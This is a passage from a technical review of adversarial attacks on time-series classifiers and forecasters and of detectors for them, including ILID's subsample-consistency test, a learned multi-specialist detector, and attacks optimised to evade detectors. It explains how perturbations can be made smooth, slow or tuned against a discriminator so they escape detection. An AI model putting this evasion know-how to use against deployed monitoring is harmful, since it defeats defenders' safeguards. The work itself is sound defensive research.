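$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_t (x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1})^2$$

A straight line scores zero. A perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 scores about 0.16 by itself, while a wave of the same height that repeats every 48 readings scores about 0.0000015. A detector of short-range roughness would therefore find almost nothing in the wave, even though the wave has half the energy of the alternating perturbation.

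#### How well a trained network recognised them

Pialla and colleagues attacked InceptionTime, a deep convolutional classifier, on all 128 datasets of the UCR archive. They then trained a smaller convolutional network to tell clean series from altered ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Attack | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|
| BIM | 62.0% |
| Their attack without the smoothness penalty | 56.5% |
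| C&W, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works | 55.7% |
| Their attack with the smoothness penalty | 54.5% |

The smoothness penalty lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. C&W was almost as hard to detect without one, so keeping a perturbation small may hide it about as well as making it smooth.

The low figures probably also reflect a weak detector. The SVMs that Kim and colleagues trained on sample entropy and $F(w)$ recognised BIM with an average accuracy of 78% to 87%, although they were tested on fewer datasets and on attacks against other classifiers. Pialla and colleagues themselves suggest that a deeper network would do better. Because their detector barely recognises BIM, its results don't show that smooth perturbations are undetectable.

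#### What smoothness costs the attacker

On almost every dataset, the attack succeeded more often without the smoothness penalty. On two datasets where Pialla and colleagues varied $\lambda$, it succeeded less often with a stronger penalty. They suggest that spikes and sawtooth patterns help mislead the classifier, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that rapid fluctuations can succeed at a smaller size. The smooth attack still succeeded about as often as BIM overall, usually with less energy.

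In one example from a dataset of beef spectra, the smooth perturbation had the most energy of all the attacks but was the only one that was hard to see in a plot. A person looking for jagged edges would miss it, even though it would be the easiest attack to find with a detector that measures energy.

Slow changes are also easier to detect by summing signed residuals. Suppose an attacker raises all 24 readings of one day by one standard deviation. With independent residuals and a 1% false-alarm rate over 480 readings, a point detector catches this about 2% of the time, while a detector that sums each day's residuals catches it about 92% of the time. The second detector is still local, because it scores 24-hour windows. The calculation assumes the change lines up with one of these windows, and correlated residuals would reduce the advantage.

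#### Adversarial training as a defence

Pialla and colleagues also retrained the classifier on a mixture of clean series and smooth adversarial examples. This reduced the attack's success rate on 122 of the 128 datasets and left it unchanged on the other six. On 72 datasets, the attack no longer succeeded on any series. They explain that the smooth examples lie close to the clean ones, so a classifier can learn to handle them. The experiment used the same kind of attack for training and testing, so it doesn't show that the retrained classifier would resist BIM or a sparse attack.

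Another check tested whether the altered series still belonged to their original classes. It used a classifier that gives each series the class of its nearest neighbour, measured by dynamic time warping (DTW), which can stretch or compress series in time before comparing them. On most of the roughly 20 datasets, the classifier usually gave the altered series the same class as the clean version. On three, it put all the altered series in a single class, so the perturbations may have changed what the series represented.

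The same comparison could help detect perturbed series. If a nearest-neighbour classifier keeps the original class while the neural network switches, their disagreement may indicate a perturbation, though the two would also disagree on some clean series.

### Hiding within the original class

Wang and colleagues designed TSFool to keep an altered series close to others in its true class, as measured by a low Camouflage Coefficient, the ratio of relative distances defined earlier. For example, a series at a relative distance of 1.2 from its true class and 1.5 from the wrong one has a coefficient of 0.8.

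TSFool looks for clean series that the classifier gets wrong even though they resemble their true class. It then moves similar, correctly classified series towards them until the prediction changes.

On ten UCR datasets with LSTM classifiers, TSFool succeeded in 88% of its attempts and had an average coefficient of 0.81, compared with 0.99 for PGD and 1.08 for FGSM. On an eleventh dataset, with two channels, every TSFool attempt succeeded and the coefficient was 0.60.

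The averages for the ten datasets leave out each method's highest and lowest values. TSFool's highest is 1.60, and it scored 1.13 on another dataset. By Wang and colleagues' definition, an attack with a coefficient above 1 is not really hidden. Over all ten datasets, TSFool averages 0.875, slightly worse than two black-box attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which both average about 0.865. TSFool was much faster than either.

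A single sharp spike may also hardly affect the coefficient, because its distances are computed over the whole series. A series can therefore have a low coefficient and still trip a point threshold.

#### The human studies

Wang and colleagues ran two studies with 65 volunteers, using altered heartbeats from the ECG200 dataset. In one, volunteers compared each altered heartbeat with both classes and chose the class it fitted better. Over seven questions, the true class received 258 of 455 votes and the wrong class 164, with the rest neutral. The true class won five of the seven questions.

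The other study compared TSFool with PGD. Volunteers chose which of two altered versions of a heartbeat fitted the original class better. Most chose the TSFool version in all seven questions, and it received 396 of the 455 votes.

ECG200 was a favourable choice for TSFool, whose coefficient there (0.63) was its lowest on the ten datasets. The questions were also about which class a heartbeat resembled, not whether it looked tampered with. A heartbeat with an odd notch could fit its class well and still make a cardiologist suspicious.

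#### Four anomaly detectors

They also tested four standard anomaly detectors: a one-class SVM; an isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate an item from the rest; the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded an item's surroundings are with those of its neighbours; and an LSTM-based outlier detector. The table shows the share of attacks each one detected, averaged over the ten datasets.

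| Detector | PGD | C&W | HopSkipJump | TSFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 49% | 13% | 16% | 10% |
| Isolation forest | 54% | 12% | 11% | 8% |
| Local outlier factor | 70% | 7% | 23% | 13% |
| LSTM outlier detector | 71% | 34% | 51% | 32% |

TSFool escaped detection far more often than PGD, but its perturbations were also much smaller, averaging 4.6% of the data's range compared with 22.7% for PGD. C&W's perturbations averaged 5.2%, and its detection rates were close to TSFool's, even though C&W is not designed to make perturbed series resemble the original class. Much of TSFool's advantage over PGD may therefore come from its smaller perturbations.

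Only 18% to 28% of the detectors' alarms were correct in the PGD tests, and only 3% to 7% in the TSFool tests. Wang and colleagues also don't state whether the detectors scored single readings or whole series, so we can't tell from these results how well local detection works.

### Optimising against a trained detector

Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, let the attacker use the detector directly. They first train a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability $D(x)$ that a series is adversarial. Training starts with strong, obvious attacks. Whenever the discriminator's accuracy exceeds 90%, they weaken the attack by a fifth and continue. This usually takes three to eight rounds and leaves the attack at about a half to a sixth of its initial strength.

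The attack then tries to maximise

$$L(x) - \alpha \log D(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the classifier's loss, which grows as its prediction gets worse. The second term is largest when the discriminator gives the series a low probability of being adversarial. With $\alpha = 0$ this is an ordinary attack. A larger $\alpha$ makes the attacker accept less effect on the classifier in return for better concealment.

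Sokerin and colleagues tested the approach on six UCR datasets, including household power use and spectra of strawberry purée. Their classifiers were a convolutional network, a recurrent network, a transformer and a state-space model. They report that the approach balances concealment and success better than the alternatives they tested.

The version based on repeated FGSM steps still usually produces a global perturbation, so concealment must depend on the directions of the changes and on steps that partly cancel. BlackTreeS, by contrast, leaves most readings unchanged.

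### Who adapted to whom

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the detector. A defender can also adapt, by training the detector on examples of the new attack. The studies differ in whether the attacker or the defender could adapt.

| Study | Detector | What the detector scores | Attack designed around it? | Detector trained on this attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Autoencoder | Whole series | Partly | No |
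| *INTARG* | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Each input window | No | Not stated |
| Pialla and colleagues | Convolutional network | Whole series | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Four anomaly detectors | Not stated | No | No |
| Sokerin and colleagues | Discriminator | Whole series | Yes | Only on ordinary attacks |

The attack by Sokerin and colleagues is the only fully adaptive one in the table, since it follows the discriminator's gradient. BlackTreeS is partly adaptive because its design relies on the fact that the autoencoder measures the size of the reconstruction error, but the attack never queries the autoencoder. The trend-adaptive attack by Kim and colleagues, which keeps its changes small where the series is flat, similarly relies on knowledge of the detector's statistics.

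The fixed detectors may make some attacks look stealthier than they would be in practice. Sokerin and colleagues keep their discriminator unchanged while the attack adapts to it, whereas both sides of a generative adversarial network keep learning. A discriminator trained on the concealed examples might detect many of them. Ding and colleagues likewise don't retrain their autoencoder or add a test for the sparse changes it misses.

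Pialla and colleagues instead gave the defender the advantage by training their network on altered series and using an attacker that made no attempt to evade it. This advantage makes the network's 54.5% accuracy on smooth perturbations more striking, but its weak result on BIM limits what one can conclude from that figure.

A defender could also run several detectors together. A point threshold would catch large changes at a few readings, sums of signed residuals would catch slow shifts, and a measure of roughness would catch a sawtooth. Having to evade all of them should restrict the attacker more, much as the attack on the simulated spring shrank when it had to evade both the plant's own detector and TimesFM. None of the five studies tested such a combination, and Wang and colleagues ran their four anomaly detectors separately.

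## Experiments that compare a model's forecasts from parts of the input

A defender can also look for an attack in the model's behaviour, by giving the model different parts of the input and checking whether its forecasts agree. An attacker usually tunes a perturbation to one complete input, so it may not cause the intended error when the model receives only part of that input. If the forecasts are consistent on clean inputs, a disagreement suggests an attack. This method needs only query access to the model and no examples of attacks.

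### A forerunner in speech recognition

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tried this on attacks that make a speech recogniser transcribe a recording as a sentence the attacker chose. They transcribed the first half of each recording and compared the result with the beginning of the full recording's transcript. For one clean recording, the full transcript began "then good bye said the rats", and the first half was transcribed as "then good bye said the raps". For one attacked recording, the full transcript was "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half was transcribed as "he goes cancer".

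The AUC here is the chance that a random attacked recording looks less consistent than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The test reached 0.936 and 0.930 on two collections of recordings. An LSTM trained directly on clean and attacked recordings reached only 0.712 and 0.645.

Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own test. Altering only the first half of a recording succeeded 2% of the time, and attacking the two halves separately before joining them failed. Their strongest attack optimised the whole recording and its first half together, which cut the AUC to 0.607 when the detector also used the first half. The AUC was 0.957 when the detector used the first two thirds instead, and 0.889 when it used a random cut between 20% and 80% of the recording. They concluded that a random cut makes the test hard to evade.

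*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested the detector and reached the opposite conclusion. The original attacks could distort the recording without limit, which should always succeed eventually, so their low success rates suggested a fault in the attacks. The new attack used nearly the same objective as the strongest original one, but required the first quarter, half and three quarters of the recording to match the false sentence all at once. It fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time, even with random cuts. The typical largest change to the sound wave rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536. *WaveGuard* (2021), a later work on audio defences, accordingly describes the detector as ineffective.

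### How ILID works

Ma and colleagues apply the idea to forecasting in a detection method called ILID (length-independence-based detection). It relies on the ability of time-series foundation models to accept inputs of different lengths. A forecaster built for exactly 480 readings couldn't process 240 without padding or retraining.

For an input of 480 hourly readings, ILID works as follows:

1. Split the input into interleaved subsamples. Taking every second reading gives two subsamples of 240, one with the odd-numbered hours and one with the even-numbered hours. Taking every third gives three of 160, and every fourth gives four of 120.
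2. Have the model make a forecast from each subsample.
3. Compute the similarity of each pair of forecasts and average it over all pairs. There is one pair with two subsamples, three with three and six with four.
4. Raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold set from clean inputs.

The usual similarity measure is the Pearson correlation. For two forecasts $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\rho(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

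which is 1 if the forecasts have the same shape, even if one is much higher than the other or swings more widely.

ILID sets its threshold at the second-lowest similarity among the clean inputs. For TimeGPT on transformer temperatures, the threshold was 0.915 with two subsamples, 0.885 with three and 0.787 with four.

Part of this drop probably comes from timing. The odd and even subsamples end an hour apart, so their forecasts are also offset by an hour. If the forecasts are perfect daily sine waves and ILID compares them step by step, this offset lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.97. With four subsamples, the offsets are up to three hours and the average correlation is 0.89. The offset affects both clean and attacked inputs, but a threshold low enough to accept the clean ones lets an attacker make the forecasts disagree more without being detected.

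#### What has to happen for the forecasts to disagree

Ma and colleagues explain ILID by saying that a perturbation tuned to the full input doesn't transfer reliably to a subsample. This can only be part of the explanation, because if the perturbation had no effect on the subsamples, both forecasts would be close to the forecasts from clean input and would agree with each other.

The weighted-sum model shows how this could happen. An attack that moves 240 readings by 0.2 each, all in the harmful direction, shifts a sum with equal weights by 48. If the signs of the changes no longer match the weights the model applies to the subsample, the shift is typically only about 3, as with random noise. ILID would then have little to detect, even though the forecast from all 480 readings could still be badly wrong.

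ILID compares forecasts from subsamples with each other, so it depends on the perturbation affecting those forecasts differently. Its detection rates suggest that the attacks in the experiments did this. The speech test doesn't have the same requirement because it compares the output from part of the input with the output from the whole. Adding the full-input forecast to ILID's comparison would take little extra computation and would cover the case where the subsample forecasts agree with each other but not with the full-input forecast.

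Ordinary noise could also make the subsamples disagree, and Ma and colleagues did not compare their attacks with random noise of the same size.

### Results for three forecasters

The main tests use Directional Gradient Approximation (DGA), the black-box attack from *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024). DGA pushes a forecast towards something like random noise without needing the true future values. Its effect on accuracy varied a lot. On Romanian electricity consumption, DGA almost tripled TimeGPT's mean absolute error, from 0.154 to 0.423. On the Illinois load data, it raised the error of TimeLLM, which adapts an ordinary language model to forecasting, by only 16%.

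The table shows ILID's error rates with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of test inputs. Each dataset has equal numbers of attacked and clean inputs. TimeGPT's rows use two subsamples, while the other rows use three or four. The number of test inputs for TimesFM, 103, is inferred from the reported percentages.

| Forecaster | Data | Clean test inputs | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
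| TimeGPT | Transformer temperature | 66 | 1.5% (0.0–8.2%) | 3.0% (0.4–10.5%) |
| TimeGPT | Romanian consumption | 82 | 0% (0–4.4%) | 7.3% (2.7–15.2%) |
| TimeGPT | Illinois load | 134 | 4.5% (1.7–9.5%) | 4.5% (1.7–9.5%) |
| TimeLLM | Transformer temperature | 69 | 7.2% (2.4–16.1%) | 8.7% (3.3–18.0%) |
| TimeLLM | Romanian consumption | 99 | 1.0% (0.0–5.5%) | 2.0% (0.2–7.1%) |
| TimeLLM | Illinois load | 113 | 3.5% (1.0–8.8%) | 0.9% (0.0–4.8%) |
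| TimesFM | Transformer temperature | 103 | 2.9% (0.6–8.3%) | 1.9% (0.2–6.8%) |
| TimesFM | Romanian consumption | 103 | 0% (0–3.5%) | 0% (0–3.5%) |
| TimesFM | Illinois load | 103 | 3.9% (1.1–9.6%) | 1.0% (0.0–5.3%) |

ILID works against attackers who don't know about it. Over all nine rows, it missed 26 of 872 attacked inputs and wrongly flagged 24 of 872 clean ones, about 3% of each. Using three or four subsamples with TimeGPT gave similar results, with an FRR of at most 5.2% and a FAR of at most 6.1%.

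The differences between rows are much less meaningful. With 66 clean inputs, one more false alarm raises the FRR by 1.5 percentage points, and most of the intervals overlap. The intervals are also too narrow, because they are computed as if the inputs were independent. There are 132 transformer inputs, half of which were used to set the threshold. Each contains 480 hours, for a total of 63,360, but the dataset covers only two years, or about 17,500 hours, so the inputs must overlap heavily. One unusual week can therefore affect several of them. The Romanian inputs also overlap, though less.

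### False alarms in daily use

At an FRR of 3.9%, a system that makes a forecast every hour would raise nearly one false alarm a day. According to the interval in the table, the true rate could be from one every four days to more than two a day. The alarms would probably come in clusters, since consecutive inputs share 255 of their 256 readings.

If attacks are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose one input in 1,000 is under attack, and the detector flags 3.9% of clean inputs (the FRR) and misses 1% of attacked ones (the FAR). Only about one alarm in 40 is real. An operator could check the meters before acting on the forecast, but discarding the forecast after every alarm would usually mean losing one made from clean input.

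The actual FRR was usually above the preset one, and the way ILID chooses its threshold explains much of this. Ma and colleagues count one tolerated input among $n$ clean ones as an FRR of $1/n$. But if a new clean input is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, the chance that it falls below the second-lowest similarity is

$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

which is almost twice as high. With 100 clean inputs, the expected FRR is therefore 2%, not 1%. Over the nine rows of the table, this formula predicts about 18 false alarms and the preset rates predict about 9, while ILID raised 24. The remaining excess could be chance or a change in the data between the two halves of each dataset.

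Ma and colleagues also tested a threshold that updates itself. Whenever ILID accepts an input, it adds that input's similarity to the reference list and removes the oldest entry. With this threshold, ILID missed one fewer attack on each of two datasets and three fewer on the Illinois data, where it also raised two more false alarms.

If the defender follows this rule literally, the threshold rises over time. Only similarities at or above the current threshold can enter the list, so new entries never lower the threshold, and it rises each time one of the lowest entries drops out. In a system that ran for months, the FRR would keep growing unless the defender added the similarities of false alarms back to the list after someone had checked them.

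### White-box attacks and the missing local detector

In the white-box tests, Ma and colleagues used FGSM, BIM and PGD to try to push TimesFM's forecasts on the Illinois data to zero. ILID missed none of the FGSM and BIM inputs and 1% of the PGD inputs. The FRR was 3.9% in all three tests because they used the same clean inputs and threshold. Even with no misses in 103 inputs, the true FAR could be as high as 3.5%.

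PGD damaged the forecasts more than DGA did but was no harder to detect. This fits the idea behind ILID, because optimising an attack more strongly on the full input does not by itself make the forecasts from the subsamples agree.

These experiments didn't include a local detector, so they can't show whether one would have missed the same attacks. If the load data are smooth enough, checking the size of each hourly change might have caught FGSM's sawtooth perturbation without querying the forecaster.

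Such a check would also have been a useful control because ILID may depend heavily on neighbouring readings. The odd and even subsamples pair each hour with the next, so they differ only by the changes between those hours. If those changes alone reveal the attack, the forecasts add little; otherwise, ILID's success would be much stronger evidence in favour of judging the series as a whole.

### The test with 40% of the readings altered

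In *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, Liu and Jiang argue that many attacks are impractical in real settings because they have to alter the entire series. Their attack changes only a limited number of time steps. Altering 10% of the input significantly degraded the forecasts of several models, including TimeGPT and TimeLLM.

Ma and colleagues also tested ILID against an attack that altered only 40% of the readings. This attack did nearly as much damage to TimesFM's forecasts on the Illinois data as the attack on every reading, with a mean absolute error of 0.403 compared with 0.425. With four subsamples of 64 readings, ILID had a FAR of 1.0% against the partial attack and 1.9% against the attack on every reading. The FRR was 5.8% in both cases.

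The proposed explanation is that a sparse attack changes each altered reading more, so dropping some of those readings makes the forecasts disagree more. This is reasonable, but the difference between 1.0% and 1.9% is a single missed input (two instead of one).

A test at 40% also provides little evidence about much sparser attacks. With 10% of 256 readings altered, each subsample would contain six or seven altered readings on average. Those few could affect the subsamples' forecasts very unevenly, which would help ILID. Or they might barely change any of those forecasts, which would then agree with each other while the full forecast was wrong.

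### Attacks that take the subsampling into account

Ma and colleagues describe the sparse attack as adaptive because it violates one of ILID's assumptions, that the attacker optimises changes to the entire input. But neither this attack nor any other in their experiments is designed to keep the forecasts from the subsamples similar, so they have not tested ILID against the kind of attack that defeated the speech detector.

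They argue that the method resists such attacks because the attacker can't predict the defender's random choices. The defender can choose the length of the subsamples, how to draw them and which pairs of forecasts to compare. Four subsamples give six pairs, so there are 63 ways to select one or more pairs. The settings then stay fixed, like a random seed.

An attack that makes all four forecasts agree defeats all 63 selections, because they all draw on the same six similarities, so an attacker doesn't need to defeat each selection separately. Using different subsample lengths is a better safeguard, because forecasts from quarters of the input can agree when forecasts from thirds don't. However, the speech attack matched only three cuts and still worked for cuts in between. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes more generally that randomness is rarely effective in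 a defence that doesn't use it in a principled way.

Yang and colleagues also tried to weaken attacks by subsampling, halving the sampling rate of each recording from 16 to 8 kHz and then restoring it. Attacks designed without this step mostly lost their effect, but attacks optimised with it included succeeded 90% to 92% of the time, though their perturbations had to be about five times as large.

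ILID might hold up better than either audio defence. The attacker has to mislead the forecast from the full input while keeping several other forecasts consistent, which could require a larger or smoother perturbation that a different detector would flag. With a commercial model, each attempt would also require more queries. Testing this would mean measuring how much damage the attack still does when the attacker includes the subsample forecasts in the objective. Such a test matters more now that *Detect, Repair and Audit* reuses the odd and even split as one step of its detector.

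### Slow perturbations as a possible blind spot

An attacker may not need to optimise through the subsampling if the perturbation varies slowly. This argument is theoretical, and no published experiment has tested it on ILID.

Suppose the forecaster is linear and applies the same matrix $G$ to either subsample. The attack then changes the difference between the two forecasts by

$$G(\delta_{\text{even}} - \delta_{\text{odd}})$$

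Each entry of $\delta_{\text{even}} - \delta_{\text{odd}}$ is the difference between the perturbations at two neighbouring hours. If the attack alternates between +0.2 and −0.2, every entry has magnitude 0.4. If the attack is a wave with amplitude 0.2 and a period of 48 hours, no entry is larger than 0.026, so both subsamples contain almost the same perturbation and their forecasts move together.

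The Pearson correlation could even rise if the attack adds the same large false swing to both forecasts, because their shapes would then be more alike than those of the clean forecasts. ILID raises an alarm only when the similarity is too low, so it would treat the higher correlation as a sign that the input was clean.

Anand and Pappas used a scaling attack on SpaceTime. If the attack scales all the subsample forecasts by the same factor, the correlation between them doesn't change.

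Using more subsamples helps a little. With four subsamples, the two furthest apart are offset by three hours, and the changes the 48-hour wave makes to them differ by up to 0.078. But clean readings also differ more over three hours than over one, and ILID's thresholds were usually lower with more subsamples. Splitting the input into long consecutive stretches, more like the split in the speech test, would separate slow changes better, but clean parts would also differ more.

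Speech recognition offers an imperfect parallel. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes an attack that removes faint components of a recording, which people barely notice but recognisers rely on. The attack causes transcription errors without aiming for a particular sentence. The temporal-dependency test detected this attack with an AUC of only 0.527, barely better than guessing. A likely reason is that the recogniser makes much the same errors whether it is given half the recording or all of it. The audio perturbation isn't slow, but like a slow perturbation, it may affect the parts and the whole alike.

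The slow attack has drawbacks for the attacker. Pialla and colleagues found that smoothness usually made attacks on classifiers less successful, although a load forecaster may be more vulnerable than a classifier because it should respond to a gradual rise in demand. Summed residuals or the matched statistic could also reveal a slow change if there were a trustworthy estimate of the clean readings. ILID lacks one because every forecast it compares comes from the same altered input.

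#### A perfectly alternating attack

The Pearson version may also miss changes that alternate between +0.2 and −0.2 every hour. These raise all the odd readings by 0.2 and lower all the even readings by 0.2, so each subsample looks like a clean series at a slightly different level. A forecaster that carries the level forward produces two forecasts of the same shape, and the Pearson correlation is unaffected by the gap between them.

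A similarity based on distance would register the gap. Ma and colleagues tested two such measures on the Illinois data with two subsamples, defining similarity as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \text{distance}}$$

With either Euclidean or Manhattan distance, TimesFM had a false rejection rate of 0% and a false acceptance rate of 1.0%, compared with 1.0% and 6.8% for the Pearson correlation. The paper takes this as evidence that the choice of measure doesn't matter much. It could equally mean that distance is the better choice, since it missed one attacked input and the Pearson correlation missed seven. It is unknown whether the forecasts for any of those seven differed mainly in level.

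### Clean series with fast cycles

ILID assumes that a clean series keeps its meaning when most of its readings are missing. Regional electricity demand fits this assumption well because its main cycle lasts a day, so keeping only every fourth hourly reading still leaves six per cycle.

Fast cycles can make forecasts from different subsamples disagree even when nobody has altered the data. Suppose a factory's load rises and falls every eight hours, and each subsample contains every fourth hour, which gives two readings per cycle. One subsample may contain every peak and trough, while another contains only the midpoints and looks flat, so their forecasts will differ strongly. Cycles shorter than two sampling intervals can appear as slower cycles that don't exist. For example, a three-hour cycle sampled every two hours appears to repeat every six.

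If the cycle is always present, ILID's similarities are low even on clean data, so its threshold is also low and attacks are easier to miss. If the factory starts the cycle after the defender has set the threshold, ILID will raise false alarms. Sharp isolated events, such as the peak of a heartbeat, pose a similar problem because only one of the subsamples may contain them.

The three energy datasets are a national total, a regional total and a transformer's oil temperature, which probably all change fairly smoothly from hour to hour. Ma and colleagues also tested TimeLLM on the daily exchange rate between the US and Australian dollars, which has no regular daily cycle. The FRR and FAR were both 2.9%, or four errors in 139 inputs, so ILID doesn't need a strong cycle to work. They didn't test ILID on individual households or machines, where fast cycles are more common.

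### How harmful the missed attacks were

Ma and colleagues also looked at the attacked inputs that ILID failed to detect. They report that about 30% of these were harmless, meaning the forecast error was no higher than for the clean version on both mean absolute error and mean squared error.

The text and the results table both list 7 harmless inputs among the missed ones, but the text gives 24 missed inputs in total and the table gives 21, so the harmless share is 29% in the text and a third in the table. The difference is in the Illinois data, where the text has nine missed inputs and the table has six. The text also names input 129 as harmless. That input isn't in the table, but input 199 is and meets the definition, so one of the two numbers may be a misprint. The table also lists one input number twice with different errors, and two rows from different datasets contain identical values.

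It is also unclear which tests these inputs come from. For TimeLLM on Romanian consumption, the table lists six missed inputs, but ILID missed only two in the main test. For TimesFM on the Illinois data, no reported setting gives six or nine misses.

Still, the approximate share of harmless inputs seems sound. In another 7 of the 21 rows, however, the attack raised the mean absolute error by at least half. The worst was an Illinois forecast whose error tripled from 0.406 to 1.245.

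The 30% should also be compared with the share of harmless attacks among those ILID caught, which Ma and colleagues do not report. If that share is also about 30%, ILID misses harmful and harmless attacks equally often. A much lower share would support the more favourable reading, that ILID tends to miss attacks that barely affect the forecast.

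## Learned detectors: comparisons, attacks on them and certified bounds

ILID looks only for disagreement between forecasts, so it can miss a perturbation that leaves them in agreement. A detector could instead combine many kinds of evidence and learn from examples how to weight each. *Detect, Repair and Audit* describes such a system for electricity forecasting and compares it with a detector that checks one reading at a time. Five of the paper's seven authors also worked on ILID.

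### Six specialists and a coordinator

The system takes a window of 256 hourly readings and gives a different group of features to each of six small models, or specialists:

- the hour, weekday, season and similar facts about the time (10 numbers)
- statistics of the forecast, such as its range, trend, roughness and number of peaks (31 numbers)
- the same 31 statistics for a second, "internal" forecast
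- entropy measures based on the internal forecast and the readings it tries to predict (12 numbers)
- error measures for the internal forecast, including its largest single error and its DTW distance from the readings (16 numbers)
- the result of a staged re-check of the input

The system needs an internal forecast because the true values for the coming hours don't exist yet when the input arrives. It splits the window into an earlier and a later part, has the forecaster predict the later part from the earlier one, and compares the prediction with the readings it received. This is a residual check like those in control theory, but the error measures summarise a long stretch of residuals at once.

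Each specialist returns a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that the window is adversarial. A coordinator combines the six numbers with the depth of the re-check, then accepts or rejects the window. Reinforcement learning trains the specialists and the coordinator together and leaves the forecaster unchanged. The reward rises when a rejection prevents a bad forecast, and falls with missed attacks, false alarms and extra computation.

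The re-check adds an output layer to the forecaster that estimates the probability of an attack. It works as follows:

1. Score the full window. If the probability is below 0.5, stop at depth 0.
2. Otherwise, smooth the window with a wavelet filter, which removes small rapid fluctuations, and score it again. If the new probability is below 0.5, stop at depth 1 and return the original probability.
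3. Otherwise, split the smoothed window into odd and even readings, pad each half with zeros to the full length, and score both halves. This is depth 2.

The reasoning is that smoothing or splitting destroys a finely tuned perturbation, so a drop in the score is a sign of an attack.

The last step seems to contradict this reasoning. If both halves score below 0.5, the procedure returns the sum of their scores. Two halves that score 0.1 each give 0.2, which is lower than the original score of at least 0.5, so the specialist's attack score falls when it should rise. The depth doesn't fully correct this, because the re-check also stops at depth 2 when the halves still look suspicious. An attack that first scores below 0.5 skips the re-check, so only the other five specialists can detect it.

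### A comparison with a local detector

The tests use DGA (the black-box attack from the ILID experiments) and GenIAS (a generator of realistic-looking anomalies). Half of the windows in each test set are clean. The table gives F1 scores for four versions of the system and for TimeGPT's built-in anomaly check. The best version uses TimeLLM as its forecaster, and the other three use a different forecaster or training algorithm.

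| Attack and data | Best version | Other three versions | TimeGPT's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGA, US regional load | 0.992 | 0.912–0.938 | 0.154 |
| DGA, Romanian load | 0.991 | 0.778–0.787 | 0.316 |
| DGA, single customers | 0.920 | 0.787–0.872 | 0.231 |
| GenIAS, US regional load | 1.000 | 0.986–0.992 | 0.253 |
| GenIAS, Romanian load | 1.000 | 0.978–0.982 | 0.162 |
| GenIAS, single customers | 0.984 | 0.914–0.946 | 0.315 |

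The best version scores above 0.91 on every combination of dataset and attack, but its lead depends heavily on the training algorithm. Replacing only that algorithm lowers its score on the Romanian data under DGA from 0.991 to 0.778.

TimeGPT's check computes an interval for each reading and flags readings that fall outside it. It is a local detector because it checks each reading separately. It is also the only external detector in the experiments. The paper mentions isolation forests, one-class SVMs and ILID but tests none of them. The first two, unlike ILID, can be local if the defender gives them short windows instead of summaries of the entire series.

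This comparison is the closest so far to a direct test of Ma and colleagues' claim that local detection is ineffective. The local check did very badly, which fits the claim, but something other than its being local is probably responsible, because its scores were well below the 0.67 it would have got by flagging every window.

One possible cause is the rule for how many flagged readings it takes to reject a whole window, which the paper doesn't give. Suppose each interval contains 99% of clean readings and the flags are independent. If one flag is enough to reject a window, the check would reject 92% of clean windows. If half of the readings have to be flagged, it would reject almost no windows, clean or attacked.

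The scores are also unlikely to be F1 scores. The Romanian test set has 450 windows, and all ten of its scores are whole multiples of 1/450, which is always true of accuracies but usually not of F1 scores. If the numbers are accuracies, guessing would score 0.5, and TimeGPT's check must have flagged clean windows more often than attacked ones on every dataset. That could happen if an attack makes a window look noisier and TimeGPT widens its intervals in response, but there could also be a mistake in the test.

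The learned system also trained on labelled examples of attacks, while TimeGPT's check had none. A fairer test would train a local detector on the same examples. The paper doesn't report how well the system detects one attack after training only on the other.

#### The size of the perturbations

The attacks were apparently large. The paper measures a perturbation by its energy divided by the clean window's total squared deviation from its mean. On the US regional data, this ratio averages 2.4 for DGA and 11.5 for GenIAS. At 2.4, the typical change to a reading is about 1.6 times the clean window's standard deviation. A few nearly constant windows can inflate the average, as they must for single customers, where DGA's ratio exceeds 500,000. But regional load is never nearly constant over 256 hours, so many of the perturbations there were probably large, and a well-designed local check might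 well have caught them.

The same ratio can be used to assess the system's repair step. After rejecting a window, the system shrinks its rapid fluctuations by an amount based on a similar clean window from the same customer's history. This removed 35% to 83% of the perturbation's energy. On the regional data under DGA, the ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.6. Replacing the window with a flat line at the clean mean would give a ratio of 1, so by this measure the repaired window was still further from the clean window than a flat line would be. However, forecasts from repaired windows were closer to the clean forecasts in every test. The repair would leave most of a slow perturbation in place because the filter only shrinks fluctuations above a certain speed.

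#### What the training adds, and the cost

In a separate comparison of ways to combine the six specialists, a simple majority vote had an F1 of 0.875, an ordinary neural network 0.951 and the reinforcement-learning coordinator 0.965. Most of the performance therefore seems to come from the features, but the paper doesn't report how well each specialist does alone. The best coordinator flagged 2.2% of clean windows, which would be about one false alarm every two days for a system that forecasts hourly.

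Detection and repair together take 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. A standard for messages in electrical substations sets a limit of 16 milliseconds, which includes transmission, so the worst case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds to send the message.

The paper assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its exact parameters, and who may use gradual shifts to avoid detection. Neither DGA nor GenIAS uses knowledge of the defence, and the paper doesn't test a gradual shift.

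### Fourier and wavelet scores

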